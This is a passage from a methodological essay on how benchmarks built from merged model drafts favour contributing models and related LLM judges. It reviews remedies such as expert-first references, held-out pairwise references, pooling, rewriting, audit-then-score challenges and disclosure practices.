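A panel can also show that a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts on their own answers with the combined verdict of three models from other families. When Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged their own answers against each other's, Qwen preferred its own 52.3% of the time, and Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's verdict does not look like bias towards itself. In a check on a different pair of models, the panel agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons, which makes it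 a useful but imperfect standard. To keep the roles separate, the researchers removed a panel member when they used it to rewrite the answers in a new style.

A panel of judges cannot cancel a bias that all of them share. A merged reference creates such a bias because every judge uses the same list of key points and so credits the contributors for the same points. In the worked example, replacing the judge related to A with a panel of four, one of them related to A, reduces A's lead over C from 30 points to about 26. Adding more unrelated judges would bring the lead closer to 25 but never below it, although a fair test would score A and C equally.

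### Varying the reference and the judge separately

To separate the two biases, researchers have to change the reference and the judge independently while keeping the responses the same. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of this test, using real requests that people had made to AI services. GPT-4 supplied the reference answers, which people checked, and graded the responses on a 10-point scale. GPT-4o scored highest at 8.15, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 7.50.

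Because GPT-4 had both supplied references and judged answers, the researchers rescored the top two models on 200 randomly chosen requests. They tried all four combinations of GPT and Claude as the source of the reference and as the judge, plus a fifth in which Qwen did both jobs. The GPT model scored higher with GPT's references, whichever model judged, and also when Qwen did both jobs. With Claude's references, the top two models scored about the same.

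Wang, Mo and colleagues conclude that any bias towards GPT didn't affect the ranking. That is reasonable for the order of the top two, but the pattern also suggests that the source of the reference affected the size of the lead, even when the judge changed. GPT, Claude or both may have benefited from being graded against their own references. The Qwen result supports GPT's lead, but Qwen both wrote the references and judged the answers, so the effects of the two roles can't be separated. The researchers present the comparison in a chart without testing the differences, and each reference came from one model.

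A current version for merged references would need more settings:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Reference | Written by experts who saw no AI drafts; merged from several models; merged without the scored model; merged without its whole family |
| Judge | From the scored model's family; from another contributor's family; from a family with no contributor; human experts for a sample |
| Scored model | A contributor; a newer relative of a contributor; an outside model |
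| Repeats | At least two independently built versions of each reference, and several verdicts from each judge |

The main result would be the contributor's lead over an outside model, L, for each combination of reference and judge. Researchers could then calculate whether a merged reference makes a related judge more biased or less:

interaction = [L(merged, related) − L(merged, unrelated)] − [L(expert, related) − L(expert, unrelated)]

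In the worked example, where the complete list of ten points replaces the experts' reference, this is (30 − 25) − (8 − 0), or −3 points. In practice it could well be positive, because Krumdick and colleagues found that judges favoured themselves more when the reference was their own. The test needs repeated versions of each reference. If scores vary as much between versions as they did between the coding rubrics, ordinary variation could look like either bias in a test with only one version of each.

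## Ways to reduce the bias and to report what remains

The surest way to prevent contributor advantage is to write the reference before anyone has seen an answer from the models it will score. Easier remedies allow some model output into the reference and try to limit or measure its effect.

### References written without the models

The dental study described earlier, *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions*, took this approach and also gave a source for every factual and numerical claim in its reference answers. Writing the reference first prevents the models from supplying points, errors or phrases, and from anchoring the writer with their drafts. The writer's own omissions remain, and can still favour a model that happens to answer as the writer does. The main drawback is the expert time it takes. The study shows that the method is practical,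 but not that it changes a ranking. The two periodontists who scored the responses relied on their own expertise and current evidence, so the reference answers may have had little influence on the scores.

Taking the reference answers from a guideline draws on a wider group of authors. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used a German guideline on mouth cancer that 24 medical societies and organisations had developed. For each of 50 questions, two reviewers independently copied or paraphrased the guideline's answer and noted the chapter and recommendation number. A senior consultant settled disagreements. Anyone with the guideline can check the answers. The guideline dates from March 2021, before any of the tested models existed.

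This works only for questions that a guideline answers. In that benchmark, 39 of the 50 questions were about a specific fact or the strength of a recommendation, and only 11 required a clinical decision or described a patient. If the guideline is old, a model can also be marked down for an answer based on later evidence.

Basing the reference on a guideline also gives an advantage to systems that can look the guideline up. Vollmer and colleagues set out to measure this effect by testing models with and without access to the guideline. Their LLM judge found hallucinations in 42% of answers without access and 4% with it. Much of this improvement is presumably real, and doctors would welcome it. But in an ordinary ranking, a system with access to the guideline has an advantage much like that of a model whose output was merged into the reference.

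Where no guideline exists, builders can use several documents by human experts. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as reports on oil and gas producers. Language models then extracted the questions that reports of each type repeatedly address, such as what gives a company an advantage over its rivals and whether that advantage can last. The resulting rubric has 8,160 yes-or-no checks, and the researchers used it to rank ten AI research agents.

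None of the ten agents' reports went into this rubric, but language models grouped its contents. When the first author checked 297 of the source questions, 78% were in a group that represented them faithfully, 15% partly fitted their group and 7% didn't fit. Using human sources removes the tested systems' content, but not the influence of the model that merges the sources.

### Experts write first and read the outputs second

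As a compromise, experts can write their own key points, save that version, and only then read the models' answers and add what they missed. This should reduce anchoring, because the experts have already committed to a view.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that experts who see an AI's verdict accept its corrections more often than its errors. The researchers asked PhD students to check claims in AI-written research reports on the students' own specialities. The students first judged each claim alone, then saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers. Of these, the students had first judged 40 wrongly where the agent was right, and they accepted the correction on 32. They had first judged 23 correctly where the agent was wrong, and they switched to the wrong answer on 4.

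The students rejected most of the bad advice and accepted most of the good advice. But on another 16 claims, the student and the agent were both wrong, and none of those errors was corrected.

Having the expert write an answer before reading a model's also may not make the comparison fairer. In the earlier example, model A makes points 1 to 6 of the ten true points, model C makes points 5 to 10, and an expert who started from A's draft gave A a 25-percentage-point lead. If the expert instead writes down points 3 to 8 first, then reads A's answer and correctly adds points 1 and 2, the reference contains the same eight points and A has the same lead.

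The builder gains a saved first version of the reference, and A and C tie when scored against it. Comparing the two versions shows that the whole 25-point lead came from the additions. If the expert had also read C's answer, the reference would have contained all ten points and the models would have tied again. Experts should therefore read answers from every model in the ranking or from none of them, although they still can't read answers from models that haven't been released yet.

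### Choosing contributors

A builder can also take drafts only from models that won't be ranked. No ranked model then gains from its own output, but output from related models may still help it. Berzak and colleagues found this kind of shared bias in grammar software. This rule also tends to exclude the strongest models, since those are usually the ones people want to rank. Older models may miss more, which makes the experts' additions more important.

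Adding contributors works differently. Suppose each of n models independently makes a certain point with probability p. The chance that one particular model is its only source is:

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For a common point with p = 0.6, this falls from 9.6% with three contributors to 0.02% with ten. For a rare point with p = 0.1, it falls only from 8.1% to 3.9%. Adding contributors therefore quickly removes the advantage from common points, but does much less to reduce the advantage from a model's unusual insights and mistakes. It also gives the experts more claims to check, and it doesn't supply points that every contributor omits.

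*AstaBench*'s measurements fit this pattern, since contributors gained less when the rubric pooled ten systems than when it pooled four. Wang, Wang and colleagues found something similar with human sources. They repeatedly chose a few reports of each type at random, kept only the rubric questions that those reports supported, and ranked the ten agents again.

| Reports per type | Share of the full rubric's questions kept | Kendall's tau with the full ranking | How often the leader changed |
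|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0% |

With one report, about 15% of the pairs of agents changed order. Part of this is due to the shorter list, because the same numbers of randomly chosen questions gave a tau of 0.78, 0.89 and 0.97. The remaining difference is evidence that one author's choice of topics can change a ranking. Ten reports were nearly as good as the full set, which had a median of 30, but this compares the rubric with part of itself, so it can't be used to find what all the analysts missed. Five AI models trained on similar text may add less variety than five analysts from different institutions.

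### Rewriting in a neutral style

Rewriting the merged reference is meant to reduce the advantage a contributing model gets when the reference contains its phrases and layout. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used references written in neutral prose with a word limit. Both rules would serve this purpose, although specialists wrote those references, so there was no contributing model's style to hide.

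The researchers argue that style didn't drive their results. Two of the ten models scored well ahead of the others, and their lead ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points across questions, although every reference had the same style. The researchers reason that a preference for that style would have produced a steadier lead. A uniform style bonus is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, but the benefit of matching the reference's style could vary by question. They didn't score the same responses against references in another style, which would have been a more direct test.

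Relying on a single reference is a problem even when its wording is neutral. Eight of the ten models averaged between 1.8 and 1.9 out of 5, closest to the label "mostly unfaithful". A correct response with a different emphasis could get a low score, so the researchers recommend scoring against several valid references.

A model can rewrite the reference answers cheaply, but its own writing habits may replace those of the contributing models. A human editor avoids this problem but costs more. Either way, someone should check that the rewrite keeps every key point, because dropping points changes the scores. Rewriting also keeps the contributing models' selection of content, including any bias in it.

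### Comparing two models on a reference from neither

A held-out reference is built without the output of the model being scored, so it directly addresses the bias from including that model's content. But giving each model its own reference can make scores hard to compare, because one reference may be harder to match than another.

Suppose we add a fourth model, E, to models A, B and C from the worked example. B makes points 3 to 8, and E makes points 1, 2 and 7 to 10. All four models make six of the ten true points, so they should tie. A also makes one false claim, which the experts accept.

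| How the builder scores the models | A | B, C and E | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference merged from all four | 64% | 55% | 9 points |
| A separate held-out reference for each model | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| For each pair, a reference from the other two models | Same as its opponent | Same as its opponent | 0 |

With separate references, A no longer gets credit for its false claim, but the references for B, C and E still contain it, so those models lose marks for omitting it. This puts A 5 points ahead. Comparing two models on the same reference, built from neither model's output, removes this effect.

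A builder could do this as follows:

1. Split every contributor's answer into claims, group the equivalent ones, and record all the models that made each claim.
2. Have experts judge the claims without seeing the sources, and add points that are missing.
3. For each pair of models, delete every point that came only from those two models or their close relatives. Keep the experts' own additions.
4. Score both models on the remaining points and record the lead.
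5. Average each pair's lead over all the questions, then combine the leads into a ranking.

If Lᵢⱼ is the average lead of model i over model j, and there are n models, a simple overall score is:

sᵢ = (1/n) Σ Lᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all the other models. These scores average zero, so a score of 4 means a model is 4 points better than the average model in the ranking.

Ranking n contributors requires n(n − 1)/2 references for each question, which is 10 for five models, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. With 100 questions and ten contributors, that makes 4,500 references. Experts couldn't write that many, but they only need to judge each claim once, because software can then produce the references by deleting points. This depends on the record of sources, so a builder who has published only a finished paragraph would have to start again.

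A comparison between contributor A and any outside model can use the reference without A, and a comparison between two outside models can use the full reference. Five contributors therefore need 16 references (10 that each leave out two contributors, 5 that each leave out one, and the full reference), no matter how many outside models join later.

The method works badly with few contributors. If only A, B and C had contributed, the comparison of A with B would use C's six points alone. A would score 33% and B 67%, although a reference merged from all three would have contained all ten points and given a fair tie. A builder needs several contributors besides the pair, or experts who add many points. The method also doesn't fix omissions that the remaining contributors share, and it still rewards a model for resembling them. Pairs may give inconsistent results, with A ahead of B, B ahead of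 C and C ahead of A, because each comparison uses a different list. If this happens often among the top models, their order isn't reliable.

### Spreading the bias over several models

*Silencer*, the project in which Yuan and colleagues had seven models write their own tests, also tried to remove the resulting bias. Its questions have definite answers, so this is evidence about a relative of merged references. The researchers first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models, which gave a relative score. Then:

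self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

A self-bias of 0.10 means that a model which should match the group's average appears to be 10% above it.

As described earlier, the researchers traced the bias to the choice of topics, the style of the questions and, above all, wrong answers in the key. Their mathematical argument shows why models do well on keys they wrote. Suppose model i gives answer y with probability pᵢ(y), and there are T models. Compare the chance that a model matches its own key with the chance that it matches a key from a randomly chosen member of the group:

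difference = (1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

Squares can't be negative, so on average a model's own key never lowers its score, and the advantage is zero only if all the models have the same answer probabilities. Suppose one model chooses the first of two options 80% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time. They match their own keys 60% of the time on average and a randomly chosen key 52% of the time. The advantage doesn't depend on which option is correct.

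*Silencer* has one fix for each source of bias. To broaden the topics, each model is given the topic lists that all the models proposed and combines the best of them. To vary the style, a randomly chosen model paraphrases each question. To correct the answer key, the model that wrote a question is given the other models' answers and reasoning, then reconsiders its own answer.

The framework then pools questions from the different models, taking more from tests that seem trustworthy. It starts with equal shares, calculates each tested model's overall score, and checks how strongly each test's results correlate with those scores. It gives tests with higher correlations a larger share and repeats the calculation until the shares stabilize.

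| Version of the test | Average self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own test | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the three fixes | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Fixed tests pooled in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Fixed tests pooled in adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the full method cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

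Most of the improvement in mathematics came from pooling rather than the three fixes. Self-bias was 0.031 with three models in equal shares and 0.008 with seven. Dilution probably explains much of this, because a model that writes a third of the questions keeps an advantage on only that third. Wrong answers were the main cause of self-bias in mathematics, but correcting the key alone reduced it by only 8%. The fixes had raised the keys' average accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the errors remained. Paraphrasing alone reduced self-bias by 11% in mathematics and 5% in language understanding, but did not reduce it in common-sense reasoning.

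Several of the models had probably seen the human-written tests during training, so those tests weren't a neutral standard. The adjusted shares also favour tests that agree with the consensus, so they can't correct a bias that most of the models share.

A builder of long-answer benchmarks could base the references for different questions on different models' drafts. Each contributor would then have its main advantage on only some of the questions. This would reduce the bias but not remove it, and models that contributed no drafts would not have this advantage on any question.

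### Letting models dispute the reference

All these methods leave mistakes and omissions that nobody notices before publication. Huang and colleagues propose correcting them later with a method they call audit-then-score. Their benchmark tests fact-checking programs on 944 claims from 20 AI-written research reports. Each claim has a verdict on whether evidence supports it and an explanation of that verdict.

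A program under test, called the challenger, first gives its own verdict on every claim. Where it disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its verdict with evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the existing explanation and changes the benchmark if the challenger's case is stronger. The challenger is scored only after this step, using the revised verdicts.

In the experiment, the PhD students were the auditors, and three AI agents took turns as challenger. For future versions, the researchers plan to rely mainly on AI auditors, with occasional checks by experts. They will start an audit only if a challenger does better than the current benchmark on the claims with known answers. This limits the auditing work, but a good correction from a weaker challenger won't be audited.

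The students were right on 60.8% of the claims with known answers when they worked alone, 80.4% after the first round of challenges and 90.9% after the third. The project took more than 400 expert hours, and the three rounds accounted for about a third of the effort. The gain is large for the extra work, but some of it could reflect greater suspicion rather than better judgment. The researchers had planted an error in 120 of the 143 claims, so a student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experiment also had no comparison group of students who rechecked the claims without an agent's help.

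Filing challenges can create a new advantage. If the auditor accepts a challenges in a benchmark of N claims, then:

challenger's new score = old score + a/N

The challenger's score can rise but not fall, because the audit covers only the claims on which the challenger was losing marks. If the challenger and the benchmark make the same mistake, nobody disputes it and the challenger keeps the credit. Another program, however, can lose marks when a verdict changes.

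In the first round, the students made 36 changes in the agent's favour on the claims with known answers, 32 right and 4 wrong. The wrong changes would have given the agent 2.8 percentage points of undeserved credit, compared with 22.4 points of deserved credit from the right ones.

This affects the project's own ranking. DeepFact-Eval, a fact-checking agent that the researchers built, was the challenger in the second and third rounds, using different underlying models. GPT Researcher and most of the other competitors could not file challenges. In the final comparison, the GPT-4.1 version of DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and GPT Researcher scored 69.1%. Accepted errors alone probably can't explain a 14-point lead, but scoring the systems against the students' original verdicts, or against verdicts without DeepFact-Eval's challenges, would show how much of the lead depends on the revisions.

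The researchers recognise that repeated revisions could tune the benchmark to the challenger's style of reasoning. They plan a new expert audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts change, and they want every published score to include the benchmark version. Builders could also let all the ranked models file challenges in the same round, hide the challenger's name from the auditor, and audit a random sample of undisputed verdicts. The random sample matters most because it can find errors that favour the challenger.

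For a merged reference, a challenge could propose a missing key point. In the original worked example, where the reference came from A and B, a challenge on behalf of model C could propose points 9 and 10. If the auditor accepted them, all three models would tie at 60%. Unlike the earlier remedies, challenges would provide a way to correct, after publication, the omission that put an outside model behind.

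### What to report

A builder who has used several of these remedies will still have some bias left. Readers can judge its importance if the benchmark publishes the following:

1. The contributors, with exact versions and dates, including any model that merged, edited or checked the reference. In *AstaBench*'s literature-review test, for instance, Hwang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 pooled the candidate points. An older Claude model's relatives may care about that as much as about the list of ten contributors.

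2. The source of each key point, listing every model that made it and marking the points that came from experts. This lets other people build held-out references without repeating the expert work.

3. What the experts changed, with the number of points they accepted, corrected, rejected and added. If they added almost nothing, the reference probably still has the contributors' shared omissions.

4. The rule for combining answers, including what happens by default when people disagree. An undisclosed default created a lead of almost 3 points in the benchmark that Kulshreshtha and colleagues audited.

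5. Who was blinded, what the builder hid from them, and how well they could guess it. Vollmer and colleagues removed names and citations from their answers, but the experts still recognised which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time.

6. Any overlap between the judge and the contributors or ranked models. Wang, Wang and colleagues disclose that one of their two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also a contestant. It placed fifth when it was the judge and seventh when an OpenAI model was, although the middle of the ranking was too close for this to be good evidence of self-preference.

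7. Held-out scores for every contributor, together with its lead over the main outside models on the same held-out references. A contributor's own score may hardly move while its lead shrinks a lot.

8. The leads between the top models under a second reference, with confidence intervals, alongside the reference-sensitivity band for individual scores. If a complete second reference is too expensive, independent experts can write one for a random sample of questions. A cheaper check is to divide the sources into two groups and build a reference from each. When Wang, Wang and colleagues split their human reports in half 200 times, the two rankings had an average tau of 0.84 and always had the same leader. Two groups of AI models can agree because they share the same omissions, so the sample written by experts is the stronger test.
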